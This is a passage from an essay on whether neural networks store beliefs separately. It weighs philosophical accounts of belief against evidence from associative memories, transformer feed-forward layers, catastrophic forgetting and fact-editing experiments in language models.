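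A test of functional distinctness therefore has to allow for losses that make sense given the content of the missing belief. If Henry forgets that the phone is unplugged and so stops believing that nobody can ring him, that is no sign of shared storage. If he also forgot his sister's birthday, there would be reason to suspect that the two memories shared a store. Similarly, learning one belief should bring some others with it. A system that learned that the phone was unplugged but still expected it to ring would have failed to take in the fact properly, however little else had changed.

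### Clark's test and Stich's reply

Clark thought one could say which belief caused an action without finding anything in the system that corresponds to that belief alone. He and Stich argued about this in *Radical Ascent* (1991). As Stich reports, Clark agreed that a true believer's individual beliefs must be able to cause things, and added that the believer must grasp the concepts involved and have a conscious mental life. But he rejected the demand for functionally discrete states, and he accepted that a network's storage might be hopelessly mixed together.

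His counterfactual test is whether the person would have acted the same way without the belief. Suppose a woman sees a car crash and calls emergency services. She would not have called if she had not believed there had been a crash, but she would have called even if she had not believed that cats have fur. We can therefore conclude, without examining her brain, that the first belief caused the call and the second did not.

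Stich objected that the test fails when something else would have led to the same result. Clouseau's hotel belief might have led to the same result if he had lacked the train belief, and Alice's trip to the office is another such case. Stich adds that there is nothing exotic about these cases.

The objection shows that Clark has not said what it is for a belief to cause something. The test is still useful when no second belief is ready to take over, as with the emergency call. An experimenter might try to repair the test by removing the hotel belief first and then checking whether Clouseau's conclusion depends on the train belief. That would show that the train belief is sufficient without the hotel belief, but not which one he used when he had both. To find that out, the experimenter would have to look at what happened in Clouseau as he reached the conclusion.

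Shared storage creates a further difficulty for the test, which requires us to imagine the woman without her belief that cats have fur but otherwise unchanged. If the same weights store this belief and her knowledge of how to use a phone, the result depends on how we imagine the belief being removed. Damage to those weights might stop her from calling, and the belief about cats would then count as a cause of the call. Clark could reply that we should ignore the weights and imagine someone who had simply never learned about cats. That gives the right answer, but the test for which belief is active then already assumes that a person could lack one belief and keep the others.

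### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists think that what goes on inside the believer matters much less. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that to believe something is just to match, closely enough, the cluster of dispositions we associate with believing it, which he calls a dispositional stereotype. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will typically say so if asked, go to the fridge if she wants a beer, feel surprised if she finds none, and conclude that there is something in the fridge. The stereotype includes dispositions to behave, to have conscious experiences, and to enter further mental states.

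No single disposition is necessary for a belief. Joe may believe that he has beer but be too stingy to offer it to a guest. Other departures from the stereotype are harder to excuse. Ellen sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when she is talking about a man. Schwitzgebel thinks that she is somewhere between believing the rule and not believing it. Once we know what she would say, feel and infer in each situation, there is no further fact about what she really believes, and no stored item inside her that we could look for to settle the question.

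*The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) explains that dispositionalism is neutral about what produces the dispositions, and compares belief to extraversion. Various things inside extraverts no doubt explain their behavior, but it would be silly to insist that each of them must have an inner switch set to "E". If someone found such a switch, a dispositionalist could accept that it exists but wouldn't define extraversion by it.

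### Belief as stored information

Representationalists think that to have a standing belief is to have a representation with the right content stored in the mind and available for use. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) say that the mind literally stores beliefs, in the same sense that a computer stores representations.

They think Schwitzgebel's intermediate cases look puzzling only because he overlooks the difference between storing a belief and having access to it. If you can no longer recall an old friend's name but can pick it out of a list, you still have the representation and have lost one way of reaching it. They also think people keep beliefs in several separate stores, and that beliefs in different stores can conflict. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south,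 and that the two were roughly parallel. If these beliefs were in different stores, he could have used them on different occasions without noticing the conflict.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that we can test which beliefs a person has stored. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127 planets, which she has to infer. They admit that timing alone won't settle every case, because retrieving a password you haven't used for years can take longer than an easy inference.

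Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main argument against dispositionalism is about causation. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and likewise a disposition to act produces no action until some mental event triggers it. A dispositionalist might reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. If the dispositionalist says this is a brain state, they object that no single kind of brain state corresponds to a given belief. If the dispositionalist says it is a psychological state, they think the only plausible candidates are representations, so the dispositionalist would have accepted their view.

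Even if representations underlie our dispositions, the second half of this argument doesn't show that each belief has its own representation. A single complicated state might underlie the dispositions that go with a thousand beliefs, which is roughly what Ramsey and colleagues think happens in Network A.

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also think of beliefs as stored information, but for a different reason. What a belief leads someone to do depends on her other beliefs and desires. Two people who believe that it is 6.30 a.m. may do opposite things, because one wants to sleep and the other has a train to catch. A belief that there is lithium in the rocks underfoot may lead to nothing until batteries make lithium valuable. They conclude that most beliefs have no typical dispositions for a stereotype to capture.

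Schwitzgebel can allow for some of this, because his stereotypes include inferences as well as actions and hold only if other things are equal. But the objection affects how one should test for dispositional distinctness. One has to ask what difference each belief would make to the same person, with the rest of her mind held as constant as possible, because differences in what two people want also affect what they do.

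### Two beliefs in one inseparable state

Suppose that a single state of Clouseau's brain is responsible for both his belief that the train is out of service and his belief that the hotel is closed, and that nothing could remove one without the other. A dispositionalist would still say he has two beliefs, because one disposes him to look for another way to travel and the other disposes him to look for another place to stay. These dispositions are as different as a sugar cube's solubility and brittleness, regardless of what underlies them. But the dispositionalist can't easily explain how Clouseau could have used one belief and not the other.

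Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum seem committed to a different answer. They describe beliefs as particular things in the mind that interact with each other. If there is only one such thing here, there are not two stored beliefs, though there might be one with a more complicated content. Their view requires beliefs to be functionally distinct, but not physically distinct. They think the search for a brain area for each belief is hopeless, and nothing they claim rules out two representations that share all their neurons, provided the mind can store and use them separately.

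Moore and Botterill's view can more easily allow for inseparable states, because they don't think all beliefs resemble sentences. Some are more like images, and others are more like maps, such as a London taxi driver's knowledge of the streets. A map carries many pieces of information in one structure. If you move a station on a map, you change its distance and direction from everything else, so you can't revise only the fact that it is north of the river. But you can erase a café without changing the rest of the map. Moore and Botterill don't discuss inseparable states, but if beliefs can be map-like, one stored representation can support many beliefs, some easier to separate than others.

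The views also differ on how many beliefs there are when dispositions conflict. Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana but is suspicious whenever he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think she has stored two contradictory beliefs, while Schwitzgebel thinks she doesn't fully have either. He allows that she might have contradictory representations but denies that a representation is the same thing as a belief.

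### Evidence that could count against each view

Evidence about networks and brains could most easily count against the view that each belief is a separate stored representation. Suppose a system could reason and act on a great many facts, but every attempt to remove one fact also destroyed unrelated ones, and the system reported what it had learned no faster than what it had to infer. We would then have to deny that the system had beliefs or give up the idea that beliefs are separate representations. A few failed attempts to remove single facts would not be enough, because they might only show that the methods were crude.

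Inseparable facts would be less of a problem for Moore and Botterill. Their view would be threatened if a system had no common store of information that it could use for different purposes. For example, a taxi driver might rely on separate habits to drive to the station, give directions to it and draw it on a map, so that correcting one never affected the others. It would then be hard to identify any one piece of stored information as her belief about where the station is.

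Dispositionalists accept both separate and inseparable states, so evidence about storage can hardly count against their view, and it can't confirm it either. Evidence about the dispositions themselves matters more. Schwitzgebel grants that if most people were like Ellen, the stereotypes would be of little use. A language model that answered a question correctly but ignored that answer when it made plans would match the stereotype only in part. That would be a reason to doubt that the model had a clear belief, but it wouldn't count against the account of belief. If such mixed cases were the rule in humans as well, it would be harder to see why we should define belief by these stereotypes.

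Schwitzgebel doesn't think his account must replace the representational one. He regards both as models useful for different purposes, and he allows that neuroscientists might one day find a specific basis for each belief. A dispositionalist can therefore ask whether stored facts are separable, as a question about what produces our dispositions, without thinking that the existence of beliefs depends on the answer.

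### Add one, remove one, activate one

Three tests of functional distinctness apply to networks and brains alike:

- Add one. Give the system a single new belief, and check that it can use it in different wordings and draw the obvious conclusions. Then check whether unrelated beliefs have changed.
- Remove one. Take a single belief away, and check that only beliefs that depended on it go too. Try hints and multiple-choice questions as well, because the system may have lost access to the belief and still have it stored.
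- Activate one. Choose a task for which either of two beliefs would be enough, and look for a difference inside the system between using one and using the other. Removing a belief won't settle this if the other would have taken its place.

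## How one set of weights stores many facts

A *linear associative memory* is simple enough to put through all three tests by hand. It is a single weight matrix that stores cue-answer pairs. Teuvo Kohonen described it in 1972, and theorists now use it as a model of how language models recall facts.

### Two facts in four weights

Let k be a list of numbers that stands for a cue, such as "the capital of France", and let v be a list that stands for the answer. To store the pair, one multiplies every number in v by every number in k and arranges the results in a table, vkᵀ, with a row for each number in v and a column for each number in k. To store many pairs, one adds up their tables:

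W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Given an incoming cue x, the memory returns Wx, which works out as

Wx = v₁(k₁·x) + v₂(k₂·x) + v₃(k₃·x) + …

Here k₁·x is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It measures how much the two cues overlap, so each stored pair contributes its answer in proportion to the overlap between its cue and the incoming one.

Suppose the cue for France is (1, 1) and the answer, Paris, is (3, 1). The cue for Japan is (1, −1) and the answer, Tokyo, is (1, 3). Each cue has a dot product of 2 with itself, so we halve each table to make the answers come out the right size. Writing each row in its own brackets, we get

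France: [[1.5, 1.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

Japan: [[0.5, −0.5], [1.5, −1.5]]

W = [[2, 1], [2, −1]]

The cue for France gives (2 + 1, 2 − 1) = (3, 1), and the cue for Japan gives (2 − 1, 2 + 1) = (1, 3). Both answers are exact, even though the two facts are superposed, with each contributing to all four weights. The 2 in the top left corner, for example, is 1.5 from France plus 0.5 from Japan.

If we subtract Japan's table, [[1.5, 1.5], [0.5, 0.5]] remains. This matrix still gives (3, 1) for France but gives (0, 0) for Japan. Adding the table back restores Tokyo without affecting Paris. We can remove or restore either fact without changing the other, even though they share every weight. So the sharing that Ramsey and colleagues found in Network A can't by itself show that a network's beliefs are inseparable.

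The memory also passes the third test. When the cue for France comes in, Japan's table contributes (0.5 − 0.5, 1.5 − 1.5) = (0, 0). The calculation uses all four weights, but the fact about Japan has no effect on the result. If the two cues arrive together, as (2, 0), the memory returns (4, 4), the sum of both answers. We can therefore calculate how much each fact contributed to an answer. Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask this about Network A. But this memory only looks things up, so we can't use it to show how Clouseau's two beliefs would function while he was reasoning.

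### Crosstalk

The example works because the two cues have a dot product of zero, which makes them *orthogonal*. Suppose Japan's cue is (1, 0) instead. Its dot product with itself is 1, so its table, [[1, 0], [3, 0]], needs no halving. Adding this to France's table gives [[2.5, 1.5], [3.5, 0.5]], and the cue for France now returns (4, 4) instead of (3, 1). This is Paris plus all of Tokyo, an error called *crosstalk*, and it occurs because the two cues now have a dot product of 1. The cue for Japan also returns the wrong answer, (2.5, 3.5), which is Tokyo plus half of Paris.

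In a plain sum of tables, subtracting a fact's table removes any crosstalk that adding it caused. Subtracting Japan's table, for example, returns France's answer to exactly (3, 1).

A better matrix avoids the error. [[1, 2], [3, −2]] returns (3, 1) for (1, 1) and (1, 3) for (1, 0), so both outputs are right even though the cues overlap. But removing a fact is now harder. Subtracting Japan's plain table leaves [[0, 2], [0, −2]], which gives (2, −2) for France. Removing Japan cleanly requires subtracting [[1, −1], [3, −3]], which pairs Tokyo with (1, −1), a direction that doesn't overlap with France's cue. This leaves [[0, 3], [0, 1]], which gives (3, 1) for France and (0, 0) for Japan. The facts are still functionally distinct, but working out what to subtract for Japan requires knowing the cue for France.

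### One matrix, several lists of facts

The original matrix, [[2, 1], [2, −1]], also returns (2, 2) for the cue (1, 0) and (1, −1) for the cue (0, 1). If (1, 0) stood for Peru and (2, 2) for Lima, and (0, 1) for Egypt and (1, −1) for Cairo, the matrix would record those two facts equally well. It is the sum of [[2, 0], [2, 0]] and [[0, 1], [0, −1]], and also the sum of the tables for France and Japan, so you can't tell from the four numbers which facts someone put in.

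Subtracting Egypt's table to remove its fact leaves [[2, 0], [2, 0]], which gives (2, 2) for both France and Japan. So cleanly removing one fact from one list damages both facts on the other.

The choice between the lists depends on which cues the rest of the system sends. If it only sends (1, 1) and (1, −1), then in practice the memory holds the capitals of France and Japan, and the other list describes questions that never come up. Functional distinctness is compatible with this, because it doesn't require that we can tell from the weights alone how to remove a fact. The result is harder to reconcile with the view, held by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum among others, that beliefs are particular things the mind stores. They would have to identify those things partly by how the system uses its memory.

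### How many facts fit in a matrix

If each cue has d numbers, at most d cues can be mutually orthogonal, so a d-by-d matrix can hold at most d facts with orthogonal cues. In the simplest arrangement, each cue switches on a different input, so each fact has its own column of weights and the facts are physically distinct as well. The matrix then uses d² weights to store d facts.

A memory can hold far more if it only has to pick the right answer from a fixed list, as a language model does when it picks the next token. The memory takes the dot product of its output with each candidate answer and picks the one with the highest score. Small amounts of crosstalk then do no harm. In the example with overlapping cues, the output for Japan, (2.5, 3.5), scores 13 for Tokyo and 11 for Paris, so the memory now gets Japan right. The output for France scores 16 for both, so the memory can't choose between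 them.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) showed that with random cues and answers, choosing from a list raises the capacity from about d facts to about d², apart from logarithmic factors. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved the exact limit for large memories. If d² is above 2n log n, where log is the natural logarithm, n facts fit. Below that, no matrix of this size ranks every right answer first. The paper also proved that a plain sum of tables works if d² is above 8n log n. For d = 1,000, the formulas give about 46,000 facts for the best matrix and about 13,000 for the plain sum, compared with 1,000 for orthogonal cues.

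Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, explain why the best matrix does so much better. Crosstalk makes the scores of the wrong answers scatter around zero. In a plain sum, the scores of the right answers scatter just as widely, so their average has to be high enough that even the lowest one beats the wrong answers. In the best matrix, the right answers all score about the same, just above the highest wrong ones. Such a matrix has to be fitted to all the facts together, as [[1, 2], [3, −2]] was for France and Japan.

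Removing one fact from such a matrix might therefore upset all the others. Barnfield and colleagues studied what happens when one leaves out a single pair and trains the memory again. They used a more lenient goal, under which the right answer only has to beat the average of its strongest competitors. Leaving out a pair affects every other fact, because its answer was a competitor for all of them. But they found that most of the change in the weights is that pair's own table, reshaped in a way that depends on the other facts. So in a memory trained on random pairs, each fact still makes its own contribution to the weights, even when the memory holds far more than d facts.

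Real cues, however, are not random. In a language model, the activation patterns for two basketball players are probably more alike than those for a basketball player and a river. Crosstalk grows with overlap, so it should mostly affect facts with similar cues. Losing one fact about a player might then disturb facts about his teammates, even though those facts don't logically depend on it.

### Feed-forward blocks as memories

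A transformer's feed-forward block has nearly the same form as this memory. Let kᵢ be the weights coming into hidden unit i, bᵢ its bias, and vᵢ the weights going out of it. Leaving aside a constant, the block's output is

f(k₁·x + b₁)v₁ + f(k₂·x + b₂)v₂ + … + f(kₘ·x + bₘ)vₘ

where m is the number of hidden units and f is the nonlinear function. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, therefore treat each hidden unit as a memory cell with a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. They conjectured that each key responds to some pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens that tend to come next.

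The formula is a sum over hidden units, but it doesn't require each unit to hold one fact. If each unit did, the facts would be physically distinct, but a block with m hidden units would hold only m facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that a block with m hidden units and cues of length d can hold roughly m × d facts, again apart from logarithmic factors, so storing one fact per unit would waste most of the block's capacity.

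Their proof also shows how the nonlinear function lets a block tell similar cues apart much better than a single matrix can. They give the first layer random weights and store the facts in the second layer as a sum of tables. Each fact then contributes its answer in proportion to a power of the overlap between its cue and the incoming one. Scaled to length 1, the cues (1, 1) and (1, 0) have an overlap of about 0.71. The fourth power of this overlap is 0.25 and the eighth is about 0.06, while the overlap of a cue with itself stays at 1. Higher powers require more hidden units.

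Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, describe a similar construction that stores F facts in about F log F weights. A counting argument shows that no design can do better by more than a constant factor. If each weight can hold b bits, P weights can be in at most 2 to the power bP different states. The answers to F facts, with V possibilities each, can be filled in V to the power F ways, so bP must be at least F log₂ V. For example, a thousand facts with 1,024 possible answers each take up 10,000 bits, which requires 5,000 weights at 2 bits per weight.

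Both constructions keep the first layer fixed and store the facts as tables in the second, so one can subtract a fact as in the worked example. Ordinary training changes both layers. A change to the first layer alters how the block matches every cue, and its effect on the output is not a simple sum. Trained blocks are also more compact than the hand-built ones. Even the best construction of Garcia and colleagues needed six to ten times as many weights to store the same facts. No one has a formula for how trained blocks store facts, so results about the constructions don't automatically apply to them.

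Garcia and colleagues prove that one can rewrite any feed-forward block, even one with random weights, as a memory of this kind. One picks a set of inputs and stores each with the block's output for it. With a suitable measure of overlap, the resulting memory gives the same output as the block for every possible input. The paper's title refers to this result, since MLPs are feed-forward blocks and a Hebbian memory is a sum of tables. But the proof works for nearly any set of inputs that is large and varied enough, including inputs the network never saw in training. It therefore doesn't single out one list of stored pairs as the facts the network has learned.

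Attention heads complicate recall further because they deliver only an approximate cue. In one experiment, Garcia and colleagues found that a block could answer every exact cue correctly while the transformer around it still made mistakes, so a network can store a fact that it can't reliably use. The transformer became reliable only when the right answers scored well above the wrong ones.

They also built a small transformer that used a separately trained block to look up who wrote each of 16,384 books. Swapping in a block trained on a revised list changed the authors the model named and barely affected how well it predicted other words. The swap separates the facts as a group from the rest of what the model can do, but not from each other, because the new block had learned the whole list from scratch.

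These results all concern recall, and networks may not be able to pack other computations together as efficiently. One toy model seemed to compute 100 simple nonlinear functions with 50 units. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the model's advantage to training targets that accidentally mixed the inputs, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Storing many facts in shared weights is also different from feature superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define in terms of overlapping directions in activation patterns.

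### Measured capacity

Experiments on transformers suggest a limit of a few bits per weight. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier estimates. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and found about 2 bits per weight when the models saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Morris and colleagues used random sequences and found about 3.6 bits. Basareh and colleagues looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise a list of random facts perfectly. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". For lists of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight.

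These figures don't show that the facts share weights. The longest list took between six and seven weights per fact, and a device that reserved seven weights for each fact would be almost as compact. The location of the facts in the network matters more. In the transformer that memorised the longest list, 99% of the weights were in the *embedding table*, which gives each entity its own row of numbers, and only 4,617 were elsewhere. Much of the storage may therefore be partly local, because the row for Paris is needed for every fact that mentions Paris but not for other facts.

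In a further experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of entities, and so the number of rows in the table. The transformer needed a list of 6 numbers for each entity when there were 9,216 entities and one relation, and 45 when there were 96 entities and 96 relations. By their formula, the number of weights outside the table grew from about 500 to about 25,000. When each entity's row has to serve many facts, more of the storage has to go into weights that all the facts use. Large language models are probably closer to this second case, because they have a fixed vocabulary and build many names out of several tokens.

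Basareh and colleagues also found that transformers need less room for facts that follow a pattern. A narrower network could memorise a list of the same length if the relation was symmetric, like being someone's sibling, or combined two others, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". They saw this only after carefully tuning the training. A network that saves space this way may not store "Ann is Bob's sibling" separately from "Bob is Ann's sibling", so it might be impossible to remove only one of them, though they didn't test this. That wouldn't be evidence against the network having beliefs, because one fact follows from the other, as with Henry's beliefs about the phone.

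### From built memories to trained ones

Training itself produces a sum of tables. Each time gradient descent corrects a layer, it adds a table that pairs the layer's input, x, with an error signal, e, which records how the layer's output should change. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write the trained matrix as

W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + e₃x₃ᵀ + …

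where W₀ holds the starting weights. This is exact for any such layer, however deep the network. For a given test input, one can therefore calculate how much each moment of training contributes to the layer's output, as we did for France and Japan. If the test input is orthogonal to every training input, training contributes nothing and the output is just W₀x.

However, each term in this sum corresponds to a training step, not to a fact. The same fact may appear in the training data thousands of times in different wordings, and a single sentence may help to teach the network several facts as well as some grammar. Irie and colleagues also note that their way of dividing up the matrix is not unique, and that more compact ones exist. Theirs has the advantage of tying each term to a known event, so it is a good record of how the network learned, though not necessarily a list of the facts stored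 in its weights.

One also cannot make a network unlearn a fact just by subtracting the weight changes caused by the sentences that taught it. Each error signal depends on the weights at that step, which in turn depend on everything the network had learned before. Without those sentences, many of the later corrections would have been different too. One would have to repeat the training without them to get the network that would have resulted.

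## Learning one fact without losing others

If someone tells Henry that his car keys are in the refrigerator, he comes to believe it and still knows his sister's birthday. A neural network usually learns a fact through training, which adjusts many weights at once. It can gain one belief at a time only if those adjustments leave its other beliefs intact.

### The effect of one training step on another fact

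Suppose a network already gets fact B right, and we train it on a new fact, A. Let θ be the list of all its weights and L_A its *loss* on A, a number that is high when the network gets A wrong. The gradient ∇L_A lists how fast this loss rises as each weight increases. One training step moves every weight the opposite way:

Δθ = −η∇L_A

where η, the learning rate, is a small number. The step moves all the weights that affect the loss on A, including any that B also depends on.

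Let m_B be the *margin* for B, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the strongest wrong one. The network gets B right as long as m_B is above zero. For a small step, the margin changes by about

Δm_B ≈ ∇m_B·Δθ = −η(∇m_B·∇L_A)

If the dot product is positive, learning A makes B less secure, and if it is negative, learning A helps B. If it is zero, B keeps its margin to first order. The dot product can be zero even if A and B use all the same weights, because changes that hurt B can cancel changes that help it.

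In a linear associative memory, the overlap between gradients comes from the overlap between cues. Suppose the memory stores only France, with the cue (1, 1) and the answer Paris, (3, 1), so its weights are [[1.5, 1.5], [0.5, 0.5]]. We train it on Japan, with the cue (1, 0) and the answer Tokyo, (1, 3). The memory currently returns (1.5, 0.5) for Japan, so the error is (−0.5, 2.5). One step with a learning rate of 1 adds [[−0.5, 0], [2.5, 0]], which makes the weights [[1, 1.5], [3, 0.5]].

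Japan's answer is now exactly right. But France's cue now returns (2.5, 3.5), which scores 13 for Tokyo and 11 for Paris, so the memory gives Tokyo as the capital of France. If Japan's cue had been (1, −1), which is orthogonal to France's, learning Japan's capital would not have changed the answer for France.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) explains forgetting in language models in the same way. The new answer determines the size of the disturbance, and the overlap between the model's internal patterns for the new and old subjects determines which old facts it affects. A large margin protects an old fact. Across four sets of new facts, the model forgot more when the patterns for the new and old subjects overlapped more before training. The account predicts which sets cause more forgetting, but not exactly how much.

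The first-order formula is reliable only for small changes. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested a first-order model on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Its predictions of how small weight changes would affect the margins of individual facts correlated with the actual effects at 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions about forgetting that they based on the first-order model failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the formula. Gradients also change during long training, so two facts that barely interfere at the start may interfere later.

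### Catastrophic interference

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe the problem could be. They trained a network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units on the 17 sums that add one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 sums that add two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this *catastrophic interference*.

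People forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then lost those pairs little by little as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen simulated a similar task, the network again lost the old pairs suddenly.

The sums were an especially hard case. Three input units coded each digit, and neighbouring digits shared two of them. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 therefore had five of their six active digit units in common but needed different answers. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem outside arithmetic. Networks that learned to reproduce patterns presented one after another rapidly lost what they had learned well. Unlike people, they did not reliably get better at telling studied patterns from new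 ones with more training.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the arithmetic experiment and checked whether the network had lost the old sums. After the training on twos, it got only 12.5% of the ones right. They then trained it on ones and threes together, and after five rounds it got 97.5% of the ones right. This recovery alone doesn't show that the network had retained the ones, because over those five rounds it did about equally well on the threes, which it had never seen before. It did better on the ones than on the threes only over the first 25 rounds. Some trace of the ones had therefore survived, but it was weaker than the rapid recovery suggests.

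French traces the interference to overlap between the patterns in the hidden units. One early remedy he proposed was to make these patterns sparse, so that each item activates only a few units. This reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many items, but it made networks worse at generalising to new ones, because generalising also depends on overlap. A network that has learned that dogs and cats have fur can make a good guess about foxes only if foxes activate some of the same units.

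### Altering one fact in a current model

The problem remains in much larger networks. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) concludes that deep networks "almost completely lack" the human ability to keep learning without losing earlier skills. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran a large test with individual facts. They built a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, all checked against the database Wikidata. Two facts are neighbours if they share an entity, so the fact that Paris is the capital of France is one link away from other facts about Paris or France.

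They used four language models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. In each run they *fine-tuned* a model (trained it further) to give one altered answer, such as Lyon as the capital of France. They then asked it about facts one to five links away from the altered one, all of which it had answered correctly before, and counted how many answers were now wrong. Across about 139,000 pairs of an altered fact and a tested one, 36% of the answers became wrong. The rate ranged from 21% for the largest model to 52% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

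Confusion between similar names explains few of the flipped answers. About 35% of answers flipped when the entities' names were less than 40% similar in spelling, as they were in 90% of the pairs. The rate reached 64% for nearly identical names, but these made up less than 1% of the pairs. However, similar spelling is a poor guide to overlap inside the model. A language model probably represents "Paris" and "Lyon" similarly, though they are spelled differently.

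These results are weaker evidence against separable beliefs than they appear, because the models that lost a third of the other facts had not trained on the altered fact alone. Each run used 650 questions: 150 about the altered fact in various wordings, 400 about distant facts, and 100 from other domains. The other 500 were meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. With four questions per step and up to eight passes through the set, a run could include about 1,300 training steps. Measuring how much damage came from the altered fact would also require training the models on the other 500 questions alone, and Zhang and colleagues report no such run.

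They prepared 50 unrelated questions to check whether a model had deteriorated in general, but they do not report the score. Other results in the paper suggest that the damage was general. In a set of runs on the 9-billion-parameter model, the flip rate was 94% at one link and 75% at five. An entity in the graph has nearly nine links on average, so five steps can lead almost anywhere. In another experiment, they altered 100 facts at once and tested facts that shared no entity with them. About 90% of that model's correct answers flipped.

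Some of the flips may not be losses of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted name, so a model that had only changed its phrasing could fail. A changed answer to a question closely related to the altered fact might also be a reasonable consequence of the alteration, as in Egan's version of Henry's story, where beliefs are gained and lost together.

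Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that "popular" facts, whose answers are shared by many other facts (the United States, for example), flipped more often than facts with rarer answers in all four models. Damage to shared weights could explain this, but questions with popular answers may also be of a different type, since many ask for a country. The researchers also conclude that altering a popular fact does more damage to other facts than altering a rare one, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a comparison with ten altered facts of each kind, 85% of answers flipped after changes to rare facts and 81% after changes to popular ones.

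So the study shows that this kind of training can do a great deal of damage, but it does not isolate the effect of learning one fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained the model on each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, it ended up answering only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. It answered 46% correctly when they instead used 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings and consequences.

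In a further experiment, they separately varied the training for an early fact and for the ten facts after it. How the model learned the early fact made no clear difference. The model still answered 44–48% of questions about the early fact correctly when it learned the later facts from varied examples, against 8–9% when it learned them from repeated statements. The model could therefore keep or lose an early fact stored in the same way, depending on how it learned the later ones.

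### Forgetting at the level of features

We cannot tell from a wrong answer what has changed inside the network. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting as a change in the network's features. Training can rotate a feature's direction in activation space or shrink its length, which the paper calls fading. Later layers may then misread the feature, or it may become harder to tell apart from others.

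They measure how cleanly a layer represents a feature by its *allocated capacity*:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ)²

Here φᵢ is the list of numbers that gives the feature's direction and strength, and the sum runs over all the layer's features, including i itself. A feature orthogonal to all the others has a capacity of 1. If a layer has only two features, both of length 1 and with a dot product of 0.6, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. If the first shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops to about 0.41, because interference from the second is now larger relative to the first's own strength.

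If a feature keeps its capacity and only the readout is wrong, adjusting the later layers can restore what the network seemed to have forgotten. Lost capacity is harder to repair because later layers cannot recover information that is no longer there.

In a simplified model, Masip and colleagues show that old features are safe if the new task does not activate them and training does not also shrink all weights. The worst case is a new task that activates the same features but needs them for a conflicting purpose. They then examined a small image classifier that learned five pairs of categories in turn. Fading seemed to cause most of the forgetting, and rebuilding the readout restored performance on the first task but barely helped with the others. The demonstration was small, and the method for finding the features is approximate.

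One feature can serve many beliefs. If a feature for being a capital city faded, a model might lose its beliefs about Paris, Tokyo and Lima together, much as a person who forgot what "capital" means would miss every question about capitals on a geography test. This would show that the beliefs depended on a shared feature, but not that the links between each country and its capital were inseparable.

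### Replay, weight protection and low-rank updates

The best-known remedy is *replay*, or rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the example with capitals, we can go back to France after learning Japan. A step with a learning rate of 1/2 makes France exactly right again and leaves Japan's answer at (1.25, 1.75), half as far off as when we began. If we keep alternating between the two, the errors halve each round, and the weights approach [[1, 2], [3, −2]], which give the right answer for both. McCloskey and Cohen's network could also learn all its sums when it was trained on them mixed together.

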